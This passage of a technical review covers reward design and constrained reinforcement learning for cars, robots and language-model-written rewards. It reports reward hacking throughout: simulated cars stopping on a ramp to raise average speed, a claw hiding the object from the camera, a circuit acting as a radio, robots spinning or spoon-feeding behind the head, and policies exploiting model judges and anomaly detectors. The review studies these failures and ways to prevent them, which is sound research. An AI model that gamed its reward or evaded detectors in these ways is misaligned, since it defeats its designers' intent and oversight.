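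A high coefficient does not show that a reward is safe, because every wrongly ordered pair lowers it by the same amount. The one error in this example is that the reward accepts a crash on every tenth drive. If a person ranked 12 drives, there would be 66 pairs, and one such error would lower the coefficient only to about 0.97.

The coefficient helped designers in two small studies. In the first, 11 practitioners chose between pairs of rewards for Hungry Thirsty, guided by a ranking of 12 recorded games. They picked the reward that trained the better policy 65% of the time when they saw only the rewards, and 93% of the time when they also saw the coefficient. Adding a plot of the rankings raised this to 95%.

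In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) then asked another 11 practitioners to tune eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad between two flags. One of the researchers had compared 148 pairs of video clips to stand in for an expert's preferences. Five participants saw the return of each clip under their current weights, and six also saw the coefficient. Policies trained on the final rewards landed on the pad 20% of the time without the coefficient and 63% with it. With groups this small, the size of the difference is very uncertain. Tuning was slow in both groups, with an average of 50 adjustments without the coefficient and 44 with it.

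The same paper therefore replaces the count of agreements with a smooth function, so that a program can find the weights. The weights learned from the 148 comparisons led to a 70% landing rate, compared with 100% for the reward supplied with the game.

In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, the method learned weights for different driving styles. For a timid style, it raised the collision penalty from the default of 0.5 to 2.4 and removed the reward for overtaking. The resulting policy had fewer collisions, left the track less often and finished further back. The comparisons used 19 car models, and the policies drove all 552 in the game, so the weights carried over to vehicles with different dynamics. But all the driving was on one circuit, and the researchers labelled the drives using measured indicators such as collisions rather than asking drivers or passengers.

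### Language models as reward designers

Language models now do much of this trial and error. They write a reward as code, read a report on the policy it trains, and revise the code. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six such methods on 21 simulated robot tasks. In nearly all of them, the language model Claude Opus 5 wrote eight rewards in each of five rounds, so each of these searches trained 40 policies.

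The study also tested 30 separate design choices. Only four clearly helped, and these were simple, such as summarising the feedback or keeping the policy from the best point in training. Most of the rewards were weighted sums, and the later rounds mainly adjusted the weights.

More rounds usually produced better policies, but the rewards did not come closer to the ones supplied with the tasks. Among 40 combinations of method and manipulation task, the distance from the supplied reward fell significantly in one and rose in ten. This resembles the overfitting that Booth and colleagues found. However, a supplied reward may not be the right one, so distance from it is weak evidence that a reward is wrong.

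Two of the researchers also watched the robots. On tasks where a humanoid robot had to walk or crawl, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the supplied reward, and the two judged all nine unnatural. To check whether the reward was at fault, the researchers programmed one robot to hop facing backwards and another to rock in place, and both earned comparable scores. In a care task, a robot meant to scratch a patient's arm scored well even though it once pressed with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

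Ratings from two members of the research team are weak evidence of what people find natural, and the two agreed less on naturalness than on whether the robot had completed the task. The force measurement does not depend on their judgement. Force is hard to see on video, so a person or model reviewing recordings could easily miss it.

### What a better weight can and cannot fix

None of these studies let designers set a limit instead of a weight, so they offer no direct comparison with constraints. The earlier examples do give some idea of how much the methods would help. In the fast and slow driving example, tests on the original road could not distinguish a penalty weight of 3.1 from one of 30, so inverse reward design would treat both as possible. If the reward for fast driving then rose from 10 to 16, a cautious car that considered weights up to 30 would value fast driving at 16 − 60 =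 −44 in the worst case. It would keep driving slowly, which earns 4, whereas a car using the written weight of 3.1 would speed up.

This repair works without a constraint. But if the reward for fast driving rose to 70, even the worst case would be 70 − 60 = 10, and the cautious car would speed up too. The protection is limited by the largest weight the designer thought plausible.

Designing a separate reward for each road has a similar limitation. If a designer writes one reward for a road where the car waits 12 seconds behind the cyclist and another for a road where it waits 30, the combined weight can suit both roads, but neither design shows that an hour's wait would need a far larger penalty. He and Dragan's search could find the hour-long wait if the simulator included one, but they assume that a single set of true weights gives the desired behaviour in every environment. That assumption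 is reasonable if the passenger wants a trade-off, and these methods are then good ways to find the weights. It is false if the passenger wants a limit that holds for any wait.

All the methods also assume that the reward includes the right features, or at least that the raw measurements contain them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that if the robot saw terrain only as colour values, probably no weighted sum of those values would express the true reward. The Lunar Lander study assumed that its eight features were sufficient. He and Dragan's method lets a designer add a missing feature later and recompute the plausible weights from all the earlier designs, but someone first has to notice that the feature is missing.

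*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) tries to deal with this before anyone chooses weights. It starts from a description of the task, lists the basic objectives, derives measurable outcomes from them, and selects a small set of outcomes that represents the causes of success. It then fits the weights to people's preferences. The result is still a weighted sum, and it will omit any objective that nobody listed at the start. A constraint needs the same measurements, so the care robot could have kept to a force limit only if somebody had thought to measure how hard it pressed.

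## Training experiments with flawed, learned and machine-written rewards

A flawed reward does harm only if the trained policy reaches the situations where the flaw matters and is capable enough to exploit it. Researchers measure this harm by training a policy on a flawed reward, called the proxy, and scoring its behaviour with the reward they intended, called the true reward.

### The car that stops on the ramp

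Pan and colleagues simulated a motorway with an entry ramp. Most cars followed a standard model of human driving, going as fast as they could and slowing when they got close to the car ahead. A trained policy controlled the acceleration of the others, using the positions and speeds of its own cars and their nearest neighbours. The true reward penalised long commuting times and hard acceleration. In one experiment, the proxy reward used average speed instead of commuting time.

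Small neural networks trained on this proxy merged their cars onto the motorway and slightly slowed the traffic there. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp, so the motorway traffic no longer had to make room and average speed rose. But average commuting time rose too, because the passengers on the ramp were stuck.

An example with invented numbers shows how average speed and average commute time can both rise. Suppose 19 cars drive on the motorway at 20 metres per second and one car waits to join. If it merges, all 20 cars drive at 18 metres per second. If it stays on the ramp, the average speed is higher, at (19 × 20 + 0)/20 = 19. Over 1,800 metres, merging gives everyone a commute of 100 seconds. If the last car waits, the other 19 take 90 seconds, but the average commute exceeds 100 seconds if the last car takes more than 290. The proxy reward is higher when the car stays on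 the ramp, however long it waits. A limit on each car's waiting time would prevent this, provided the designer thought to measure waiting times.

Average speed was one of four proxies in the traffic simulations.

| Flaw in the proxy | True reward fell as networks grew | Sudden shift in behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for acceleration too small | No | No |
| Penalty for changing lanes too small | Yes | Yes |
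| Average speed instead of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |

The first two proxies both include the right terms but give one too little weight. Only one proxy caused harm, and it would have been hard to predict which from the formulas.

Pan and colleagues tested nine proxies in all, including some for an epidemic, insulin dosing and a video game. The true reward fell in five of the nine cases. One of those five, the insulin simulation, is debatable because the proxy measured the patient's health risk, while the "true" reward measured the expected cost of treatment, including hospital visits. Larger networks gave more insulin, which reduced the risk but cost more, and many patients would call that an improvement.

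### Larger networks and finer control

The researchers varied the size of the networks by a factor of between 100 and 10,000, depending on the simulation. In four of the five harmful cases, including all three in traffic, the true reward dropped suddenly once the network reached a certain size. A developer who tested only smaller networks would have seen little sign of this drop.

Other improvements had similar effects. When the policy could choose its acceleration in finer steps, the proxy reward stayed about the same but the true reward fell. In the video game, longer training first raised both rewards, then lowered the true reward.

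The goal and the road stayed the same in these runs, so the rewards were wrong from the start and better policies exposed the fault. A company that upgrades its network but keeps its reward could expose a fault in that reward the same way. Finer control is closer to a scenario change, since it alters how the car responds to the policy's commands.

Pan and colleagues also tested whether software could detect a bad policy by comparing its actions with those of a trusted one. They measured the chance that a detector would rate a random bad policy as more suspicious than a random acceptable one, so 50% is no better than guessing. When average speed had replaced commuting time in the reward, three detectors scored 53%, 55% and 71%. Each scored below 60% on at least one problem.

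### Staying close to ordinary driving

Average speed is a sensible proxy as long as cars drive the way people usually do. Human drivers rarely stop indefinitely on a ramp, so in ordinary traffic high speeds go with short commutes. *Correlated Proxies* formalizes this observation by defining a reward as a proxy if its correlation with the true reward, ρ, is positive over the states and actions that a base policy visits. Here the base policy is the model of human driving. The two rewards may differ by any amount elsewhere.

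The correlation between average speed and the true reward depends heavily on the base policy. It was clearly positive over human-like driving, but negative when Pan and colleagues measured it over drives by their own policies.

The definition leads to a guarantee. Let ΔP be the gain in average proxy reward per step over the base policy, and ΔT the gain in average true reward, each in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. Then

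ΔT ≥ (ΔP − √((1 − ρ²)χ²)) / ρ

The quantity χ² measures how differently the two policies spend their time. For each state and action, divide the new policy's share of time by the base policy's share and subtract 1. χ² is the average of the results over the new policy's time. Suppose human drivers stand still on the ramp 0.1% of the time and the new policy does so 10% of the time. If everything else is the same,

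χ² = 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × (0.9/0.999) − 1 ≈ 9.8

With ρ = 0.8, the formula guarantees a true improvement only if the proxy gain exceeds √(0.36 × 9.8), or about 1.9 standard deviations. For a policy closer to human driving, with χ² = 0.25, the threshold is only 0.3 standard deviations.

Developers who train language models on human feedback usually penalise a different measure, the KL divergence. In the ramp example it would be about 0.37. If human drivers stopped on the ramp only 0.01% of the time, χ² would rise tenfold to about 100, but the KL divergence only to 0.60. The KL divergence is therefore a weaker penalty on behaviour that people almost never show. The usual penalty also compares only the actions the policies choose, not the states they reach, although braking slightly more at every moment can eventually leave a car in a state that human drivers never reach.

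To apply the guarantee, the researchers subtracted a multiple of √χ² from the proxy return during training. In the traffic simulation, human-like driving had a true reward of about −2,280. Training on the proxy alone gave −57,380, which is 25 times as bad. Adding the penalty gave −1,150, and training directly on the true reward gave −930. The penalised policy thus achieved about 84% of the improvement that came from training on the true reward. Penalising differences in actions also worked fairly well here, giving −1,290, but in the insulin simulation it failed to improve on the base policy.

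For these results, the researchers used the true reward to choose the best of several penalty strengths. A designer who lacks the true reward can't do that. The strength is another fixed weight, and its right value depends on ρ, which the designer can't calculate either. The guarantee applies to only one set of roads. Human drivers visit different states on different roads, so ρ may change, and the designer would have to estimate it again.

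### Preparing for the worst plausible reward

If the designer knows only that the true reward correlates with the proxy, many different rewards fit that description. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train a policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. They derive that worst case exactly:

ΔT ≥ ρΔP − √((1 − ρ²)(χ² − ΔP²))

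For ρ = 0.8, ΔP = 0.4 and χ² = 0.25, this guarantees a true improvement of 0.14, compared with 0.125 from the earlier formula. A second version requires the true reward to be a weighted sum of known features, so only the weights vary in the worst case. In traffic, these features were speed, acceleration and headway (the gap to the car in front).

The table gives the traffic results on a scale where human-like driving scores 0. The worst cases assume a correlation of 0.3.

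| Training method | True reward | Worst case over all rewards | Worst case over weighted sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty from *Correlated Proxies* | 16.9 | −19,600 | −0.69 |
| Worst case over all rewards | 12.7 | −268 | −0.06 |
| Worst case over weighted sums | 16.5 | −11,900 | 0.20 |

Preparing for every possible reward lowered the true reward by about a quarter compared with the earlier penalty. The version limited to weighted sums lowered it only slightly and still did better than human-like driving under the least favourable weights. But this version depends on having the right features. When Liu and colleagues recalculated the worst case with commuting time in place of speed, its score fell from 0.20 to −0.12.

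The designer can also use the worst-case weights to see which wrong assumption about passengers would matter most. For the policy in the second row, the weights are 0.96 on headway (following distance) and almost zero on speed and acceleration, whereas the proxy gave headway only a tenth of the weight of the other two features. This policy will therefore disappoint passengers most if they care more about following distance than the designer assumed.

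The very large negative numbers deserve some caution because they are worst cases over all rewards with the required correlation, including absurd ones, and exclude drives that reach states the base policy never visits. They also partly reflect imperfect training. At a correlation of 0.9, a policy trained for that correlation had a worst case of about −9,330, while one trained for 0.3 had a worst case of only −22. Perfect training would have made the first policy at least as good as the second, since its objective was to maximise that worst case.

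### A claw, a humanoid and a circuit

Dharna and colleagues collected first-hand accounts of surprising machine behaviour, including some from robotics. In one experiment from 2017, people watched pairs of video clips of a robot claw and chose the clip in which it came closer to grasping an object. The trained policy moved the claw between the camera and the object, so the claw only appeared to hold the object. The reward was wrong from the start, without any change in the scenario, because it measured how the grasp looked from one angle. The researchers fixed the problem by adding visual cues that helped people judge depth.

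Walking simulations usually end an attempt when the robot's torso drops below a certain height. This saves computing time and keeps the thrashing after a fall from obscuring which earlier steps were good. In 2024, Batra and colleagues changed a simulated humanoid's environment by removing this cutoff while searching for as many different gaits as possible. The robot dropped to the ground and slid along on its hips, its feet almost never touching the floor. This is weak evidence about badly weighted preferences, because the training rewarded variety and the researchers were curious to see what would happen. But it shows that the cutoff, though meant to make training easier, had worked as a hard constraint on posture.

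A third case involved physical hardware, though not a robot. In 2002, Bird and Layzell used an automated search to configure a circuit to produce a steady signal of 25,000 cycles per second. One circuit earned a nearly perfect score by acting as a radio and amplifying signals from computers in the laboratory. The score was flawed from the start because it rewarded any output that looked stable for two thousandths of a second. The circuit also depended on its surroundings and would probably have stopped working in a room without computers.

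### Fitting a reward to people's choices

A designer who doubts a hand-written formula can learn the reward from people instead. They watch two attempts at a task, A and B, and say which is better. The standard model assumes that they choose B with probability

P(B over A) = exp(R(B)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

where R is the return of each attempt. If B has a return of 3 and A has a return of 1, for example, people choose B about 88% of the time. A neural network assigns a reward to every step, and training adjusts it until the recorded choices are as probable as possible. A second round of training then produces a policy that maximises the learned reward.

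Learning a reward from people's choices between attempts removes the need to set weights by hand. However, the choices show only which whole attempts people prefer, and many different rewards for individual steps can fit the choices equally well.

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested learning a reward from preferences on simulated robots. They generated attempts by mixing a skilled policy's actions with varying amounts of random movement, and a program used the true reward to choose the better attempt in each pair. They trained the learned reward on 52,326 comparisons and tested it on 1,770 new ones.

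| Task | Correct predictions on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target with a two-part arm | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a patient with a spoon | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch on a patient's arm | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

Poor training could also have caused these failures, so Tien and colleagues used the learned reward to score both the failing policy and the policy trained on the true reward in each task. The failing policy scored higher in all three tasks. In the feeding task, it scored 277, while the policy trained on the true reward scored 124. The failures therefore came from the learned reward, and better training on it would not have helped.

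In nearly all the recorded feeding attempts, the spoon approached the mouth from in front. The learned reward therefore used the signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth instead of the distance between them. This difference might be +10 when the spoon is 10 centimetres in front of the mouth and −10 when it is 10 centimetres behind. The learned reward was even higher at −10 than at 0, where the spoon reaches the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon past the patient's face and behind the head.

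The robot was supposed to reach for a target, but it folded its arm and spun. In the recorded attempts, fast joint movement coincided slightly more often with high reward, so the reward network gave it a small positive weight. That weight hardly mattered at the speeds in the data, but the trained policy spun so fast that the speed term outweighed everything else in the reward.

### What helped and what did not

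Increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised the success rate from 5.7% to 60.3% for feeding, but only from 0% to 1.3% for itch scratching. At ten seconds per comparison, one person would need about 145 hours to make the largest set. Real people would also make mistakes. When Tien and colleagues added various kinds of error to the simulated choices, the robots did much worse, although the learned rewards still predicted new comparisons accurately.

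The choice of measurements mattered more. Performance on the reaching task improved almost steadily as the researchers removed irrelevant measurements, such as joint speed. In a version of the feeding task, the success rate was 97.3% when the learned reward included information about the food and 4.0% when it did not. Without that information, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. On the itch-scratching task, performance rose sharply when the researchers added a single indicator of whether the robot had scratched the itch, even though this could be calculated from measurements the network already had.

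Reward learning worked better when the true reward was simple. For a running robot whose true reward depended almost entirely on forward speed, rewards fitted to the two larger sets of comparisons roughly matched it.

Tien and colleagues tried two repairs, and both failed. In one, they repeatedly collected new comparisons that included the latest policy's behaviour and updated the reward, but performance was still poor after 50 rounds. In the other, they penalised the policy for leaving the states in the original data, which made the results worse. This seems to conflict with *Correlated Proxies*, where a similar penalty worked. One difference is that Tien and colleagues trained the network that detects unfamiliar behaviour once and then froze it, so the policy could learn to exploit the detector too, whereas the detector in *Correlated Proxies* kept learning alongside the policy. Liu and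 colleagues found that even this detector needed more training, because the policy still visited some states that human-like drivers never reached.

These experiments kept the task and surroundings fixed, but maximising the learned reward still took the robot into situations that the data did not cover. A scenario change can do the same without further training. For example, if the patient sat facing the other way, the signed difference could be wrong from the robot's first movement. Measuring accuracy on new comparisons would not reveal this if those comparisons came from the original seating arrangement.

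*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) proposes giving less weight to rewards that look unreliable. The method trains several estimates of the future return, collects several ratings for each action, and discounts the reward where either the estimates or the ratings disagree. It reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6% in simple grid worlds with simulated raters.

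The method relies on wrong rewards also being uncertain, which was not true of the claw. Everyone watching from the same camera could have agreed that it was holding the object. The estimates of future return could also converge if the policy repeated the trick often enough. Disagreement is a better sign of an unfamiliar situation than of a consistent mistake.

### Rewards from models and benchmark scores

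Human judgements are slow to collect, so some developers get the reward from a model or a benchmark instead. A language model can write the reward as code or judge behaviour directly.

In a test with written text, *Correlated Proxies* used a small model's ratings as the proxy and a larger model's ratings as the true reward. Training on the small model's ratings alone reduced the true reward from 16.4 to 9.2, while adding the χ² penalty raised it to 16.9. The researchers did not train a policy on the larger model's ratings for comparison because they had found that a policy could exploit those too. In a similar test by Liu and colleagues, using several judges raised the true reward only slightly, from 15.97 to 16.12, compared with 16.51 for the χ² penalty.

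These results concern text, so they don't measure how often robots would fail. But a vision-language model, which can compare camera images with a written description of the task, could make the same mistake as the people who watched the claw, because it too has only the camera's view.

Dharna and colleagues describe a related failure in simulated robotics, where the reward came from comparing two policies. A third policy applied forces to the robot's joints and received a higher reward when the first policy outperformed the second. This was meant to create tasks that were difficult for the second policy but possible. Instead, the third policy appeared to distinguish between the two, and it made the task easier for the first and harder for the second. The reward was wrong from the start because it increased with any performance gap in the first policy's favour, whatever the cause.

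Driving benchmarks combine several measurements into one score, which developers can also use as a reward for fine-tuning. Suppose a collision multiplies the completed share of the route by 0.6 in CARLA's main score. A blocked car that has completed 50% of its route scores 50 if it waits, but 60 if it forces its way through, hits something and finishes. At 70%, waiting scores 70 and colliding and finishing still scores 60. The collision therefore scores higher than waiting if the blockage comes before the 60% mark and lower if it comes later, although the collision is equally bad in both places.

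Each further collision also loses fewer points than the one before. On a completed route, the first takes away 40 points and the second only 24. A lower factor moves the mark closer to the start, but any factor above zero leaves some stretch of road where a collision gives the higher score. A factor of zero removes that stretch, because every drive with a collision scores nothing.

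## Training cars and robots under constraints

With a constraint on collisions, designers don't have to choose a collision factor like the one in CARLA's main score. Training usually still involves a penalty, because most learning algorithms can only maximise a single number, but the training procedure keeps adjusting the penalty weight until the policy meets the limit.

### Adjusting the penalty weight during training

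Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, trace the standard method to a 1958 proposal by Uzawa and colleagues. It works as follows:

1. Let the current policy drive for a while and estimate its average cost, C.
2. If C is above the threshold d, raise the penalty weight λ. If C is below d, lower λ, but never below zero.
3. Update the policy to increase R − λC with the new weight.
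4. Return to step 1.

Step 2 uses the rule

new λ = max(0, λ + η(C − d))

where the step size η sets how strongly λ reacts. Researchers call the changing weight the multiplier, because in favourable cases it approaches the Lagrange multiplier λ*. In a common version, which *SGPC* (2026) describes, one neural network predicts future reward, another predicts future cost, and the policy update uses both predictions.

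In the earlier driving example, fast driving earns 10 with two close passes per drive, slow driving earns 4 with none, and the limit is one. Suppose η is 2, λ starts at 0, and each round of training finds the best policy for the current λ.

| Update | λ | Fast scores | Slow scores | Policy | Cost | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 4 | Always fast | 2 | 0 + 2 × (2 − 1) = 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 4 | Always fast | 2 | 2 + 2 × (2 − 1) = 4 |
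| 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 | Always slow | 0 | 4 + 2 × (0 − 1) = 2 |

After the third update λ is back at 2, so the car drives fast again and the cycle repeats. Over a full cycle the car averages one close pass per drive and an average return of 7, which is the best return within the limit. But no single policy in the cycle achieves this result. If training stops at the wrong moment, the car averages twice the limit on close passes.

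In practice, each round changes the policy only slightly, so the swings are smaller but still occur. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, note that the standard rule responds only to accumulated excess cost. They add a term for the current excess, which disappears as soon as the excess does, and a term for the rate of change, which can raise the penalty before a climbing cost crosses the limit. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) uses this method to train a car for emergencies.

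A designer who switches to constraints still has settings to tune. According to *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a collection of test environments and algorithms, too large a step size makes the multiplier oscillate and too small a one slows training. A high starting value makes early exploration safer but can keep the policy from learning the task. Oscillation was still a research problem in 2026, when *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposed another controller to reduce it and tested it only in simulation. The multiplier's settings affect how well training works, whereas a fixed λ also determines which behaviour the designer is asking for.

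### Limits on how often something may happen

Roy and colleagues studied how much constraints could reduce the need for reward tuning. Working with the game company Ubisoft, they trained a video-game character to reach a goal under up to three rules: it had to look at a marker 90% of the time, stay off lava 99% of the time, and avoid running out of energy 99% of the time.

The first experiments used fixed penalties, with seven possible weights for each rule. With one rule, all seven runs satisfied it and many also did well at the task. With two rules, 2 of the 49 combinations gave a good policy that satisfied both. With three rules, none of the 343 combinations gave a good policy that satisfied them all.

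The constrained version defines each cost as 1 on steps where the unwanted behaviour occurs and 0 otherwise. The average cost is then the fraction of steps on which the behaviour occurs, so "off the lava 99% of the time" becomes a threshold of 0.01. The threshold can be set without first training an unconstrained policy to see what costs are typical, as other researchers had needed to do.

The method satisfied each of five constraints when Roy and colleagues imposed them one at a time. When all five were imposed together, the character obeyed them but never learned to reach the goal, like the car that stays parked in the audits of driving rewards. The researchers fixed this by adding a sixth constraint, that the character must reach the goal in 99% of attempts. Training went faster still when this constraint's multiplier also increased the weight on the main reward.

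Limits that take a long time to meet were also a problem. One test required the character never to touch the ground, which was impossible. The multiplier for that limit kept growing until training collapsed. Forcing all the weights to add up to 1 prevented the collapse.

A constrained run with all five rules took 10 million steps, while the search over three penalties took about a billion (343 runs of 3 million steps each). Roy and colleagues acknowledge that a more efficient search would have narrowed the gap, and the comparison leaves out the work of inventing the two fixes. The study also used only environments whose conditions do not change between training and use, so it provides little evidence about scenario changes.

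*Constrained Reinforcement Learning and self driving cars*, by Brodeur, describes an internship project that applied the method to vehicles in video games, where one existing reward function was almost 400 lines long. Brodeur set limits on leaving a given path, driving too slowly and driving too fast. Because a vehicle is almost always above or below its exact target speed, the shares of time it was allowed to drive too slowly and too fast had to add up to more than 100%. Limits of 40% each, for example, would have been impossible to meet.

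A few hours into training, the vehicles turned round and drove away from their destinations at the target speed. This broke no constraint, because the path constraint measured only a vehicle's sideways distance from the path. Adding a fourth constraint, on progress along the path, solved the problem. Leaving out progress was the same kind of mistake as in the CoastRunners boat race, and writing the preferences as constraints did not prevent it. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, 2024), the doctoral thesis that contains the original study, treats constraints as one tool among several and concludes that no universal solution exists.

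### Legged robots with fewer reward terms

Reward functions for walking robots often have ten or more terms, many of which are really limits, such as a motor's maximum safe torque. Several teams have moved such terms into constraints and tested the results on hardware. *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2023) and *CaT* (Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues, 2024) trained four-legged robots to cross rough ground. *Constraints as Rewards* (Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues, 2025) trained a robot with six wheeled legs to stand up. *ECO* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a 70-centimetre humanoid to walk using less energy.

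| Study | Left in the reward | Constraints | Result on the real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 3 terms, compared with 12 in a reward-only version | 11 | Joint angles, speeds and torques out of range at most 0.7% of the time, with a limit of 2.5% |
| Chane-Sane and colleagues | Following the commanded speed | More than 60 | Crossed 79% of obstacles, with too much torque 0.5% of the time |
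| Ishihara and colleagues | Nothing | 5 kinds, including 12 limits on the final pose | Stood up from all 19 starting poses |
| Huang and colleagues | 12 terms, after removing 3 | 2 | Used less than half the energy of a policy trained with an energy penalty |

Kim and colleagues ran the test most relevant to scenario changes. After carefully tuning the 12-term reward for a robot called Raibo, they used both the constrained and reward-only versions to train new policies in simulation for Anymal C, a robot twice as heavy with differently shaped legs. They kept every reward weight the same apart from an automatic correction for mass. The constrained policy followed speed commands about as well as Raibo's had. The reward-only policy followed them poorly and held its legs far from their normal position. One of the 12 reward terms was meant to prevent this, but it was too small relative to the others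 on the new body.

This agrees with Lindner and colleagues' result in the driving simulator, although here the dynamics changed rather than the goal or the road. The comparison covers only one pair of robots and one tuned reward, and the people who tuned that reward were proposing the alternative. Some of the numbers also did not carry over across the seven robots, which weighed from 11 to 135 kilograms, so Kim and colleagues adjusted one reward weight and several thresholds. For instance, smaller robots had to lift their feet 5 centimetres instead of 7.

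On Raibo itself, constraints did not improve performance. The average error in following commands was 0.36 with the tuned reward and 0.50 with the constraints. Changing the shape of one remaining reward term brought the constrained error down to 0.37, with similar torque. If the robot and its surroundings will never change, and someone has already tuned the weights, a weighted sum may be just as good.

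Tuning penalty weights can take a while, as a small example from the same paper shows. A simulated robot bumped its body on the ground, let its feet slip and did not follow the intended gait. The engineer tried penalty weights of 1, 100 and 10,000 to stop the body contact. The weight for slipping went from 1 to 100 to 10,000, then back to 1,000 because the highest value made the robot walk badly. Fixing the gait then increased the slipping again. The process took nine training runs, compared with three when the engineer added one constraint at a time. The example illustrates the difference, but the researchers wrote the scenario themselves, so it does not measure how much time engineers save in general.

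### Other ways to enforce a limit in training

Kim and colleagues added log(d − C)/t to the return for each constraint instead of using a multiplier. This term falls towards minus infinity as the cost C approaches its limit d, and t sets how close the cost can get before the term matters much. The policy breaks most limits at the beginning of training, so the procedure starts with looser limits and tightens them. One setting, t = 100, worked for all seven robots. With t = 1,000, a measure of unwanted body motion reached 0.45, above its limit of 0.35. With t = 10, the policy stayed far inside every limit but followed commands less well.

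Chane-Sane and colleagues used a simpler method. Whenever the robot breaks a constraint, all its reward from that step on shrinks by a fraction

δ = p × (size of the violation / largest recent violation)

where p is the maximum for that constraint. Suppose a joint exceeds its torque limit by 0.5 newton metres, the largest recent excess was 2, and p is 0.2. Then δ is 0.05, and the robot loses 5% of everything it would have earned from that step on. If it breaks several constraints at once, only the largest δ counts.

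The robot learned nothing when p was 1 for every constraint. Chane-Sane and colleagues attribute this to overly strict enforcement, which hinders exploration. They kept p at 1 for collisions and hard footfalls, but raised it from 0.05 to 0.25 during training for the other constraints. A strict limit from the first step can therefore prevent learning, as the crash penalty of eight million could.

One constraint kept the robot's body level, which looks natural on flat ground but makes climbing nearly impossible. Chane-Sane and colleagues switched off this and other style constraints on rough ground. When they left the constraints on everywhere, the share of obstacles the real robot crossed fell from 79% to 34%. On a platform about as high as the robot's body, it fell from 78% to 18%. A constraint's threshold, like a reward weight, can become wrong when the surroundings change, and here the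 designers had to foresee the exception.

In another version, they also made following the commanded speed a constraint. Success rose to 91%, but the robot exceeded its torque limit 1.7% of the time instead of 0.5%. The study shows that constraints can work on a real robot with dozens of limits, but not that constraints work better than weights, because it did not include a comparison with a policy trained on a well-tuned weighted reward.

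Ishihara and colleagues removed the reward, so the multipliers alone determined how much each requirement mattered. The weight on keeping the body level rose during the first part of training and fell once the robot could do it, which gave the limits it still broke more influence. In simulation, the robot failed to stand upright with any of five hand-written rewards, but succeeded with only the constraints on final pose and falling. The researchers do not rule out that another reward could have worked. They note that their approach does not suit goals without a natural threshold, such as walking as fast as possible.

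The choice of algorithm mattered a great deal. Both Chane-Sane and colleagues' method and a widely used multiplier method failed on the standing-up task. A likely reason is that the task's most important constraints apply only at the last step, since both methods also failed to balance a pendulum when the constraint applied only at the end.

### Thresholds also need tuning

Huang and colleagues first tried to reduce a humanoid's energy use with a penalty in the reward. They tested nine weights from 0.001 to 0.1, and none worked. Low weights saved no energy, while high weights made the humanoid unstable and prone to falling. When they instead set a limit of 60 joules per 24-second walk, training reliably reached that target.

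The researchers found the 60-joule threshold by starting from the energy use of the unconstrained policy and searching downwards, which took about four hours per threshold. The right threshold also rose with the target speed, from 60 joules at 0.1 metres per second to 70 at 0.15 and 80 at 0.2. A preference such as "use little energy" may therefore need a new threshold when the goal changes, whereas a motor's torque limit comes from the hardware and stays the same at every speed. This supports the division that Ramirez and colleagues recommend between firm requirements and softer preferences.

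Huang and colleagues also found that training became less stable as they added constraints, and they settled on two. They suggest that a humanoid has a much smaller range of workable movements than a four-legged robot. But Kim and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid, Atlas, with 11 constraints, so the difficulty may depend on the training method as well as the robot's body.

### Driving under a cost limit

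Driving studies since 2024 have mostly used the same methods. In *Safe CoR*, Kwon, Lee and colleagues trained policies in the driving simulator MetaDrive, where the cost rises by 1 for events such as a collision or leaving the road. They also gave the policies examples from two other trained drivers, a fast one and a cautious one. A policy earned extra reward for resembling the fast driver, but doing so also tightened the limit on cost.

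An ordinary learning algorithm without a cost limit never reached the destination. One constrained algorithm, OffTRC, reached it on 94% of drives, with an average of 23 collisions and road departures per drive. Adding the examples reduced that average to 9, and the car reached its destination on 93% of drives. Human drivers had no collisions or road departures. The cost limit was lenient, at 0.02 per step, or 20 over a full drive of 1,000 steps. Constrained training can get a car to its destination, but a policy that meets its constraint may still drive far worse than any passenger would accept. Kwon and colleagues did not test a range of fixed penalties, so it is unclear whether the constraint was responsible for the improvement.

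A limit on the total also lets the car break a rule badly at one moment and make up for it by behaving well the rest of the time, as *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. Some researchers therefore let the multiplier depend on the state, so it can be near zero on an empty road and high beside a cyclist. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025) trains a driving planner this way and treats the multiplier as infinite above a certain value, so that it also indicates how dangerous a state is.

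*Expert Knowledge-driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Racing* (2026) sets a separate threshold and multiplier for each of two limits on the car's dynamics. The car therefore cannot use slack in one limit to exceed the other, which the single combined cost in Lindner and colleagues' experiment allowed.

### What happens when training stops

All these methods enforce the limit only during training, through a multiplier or some other penalty. The finished policy only maps states to actions, so if the scenario changes, it does not measure the new cost or compare it with the threshold.

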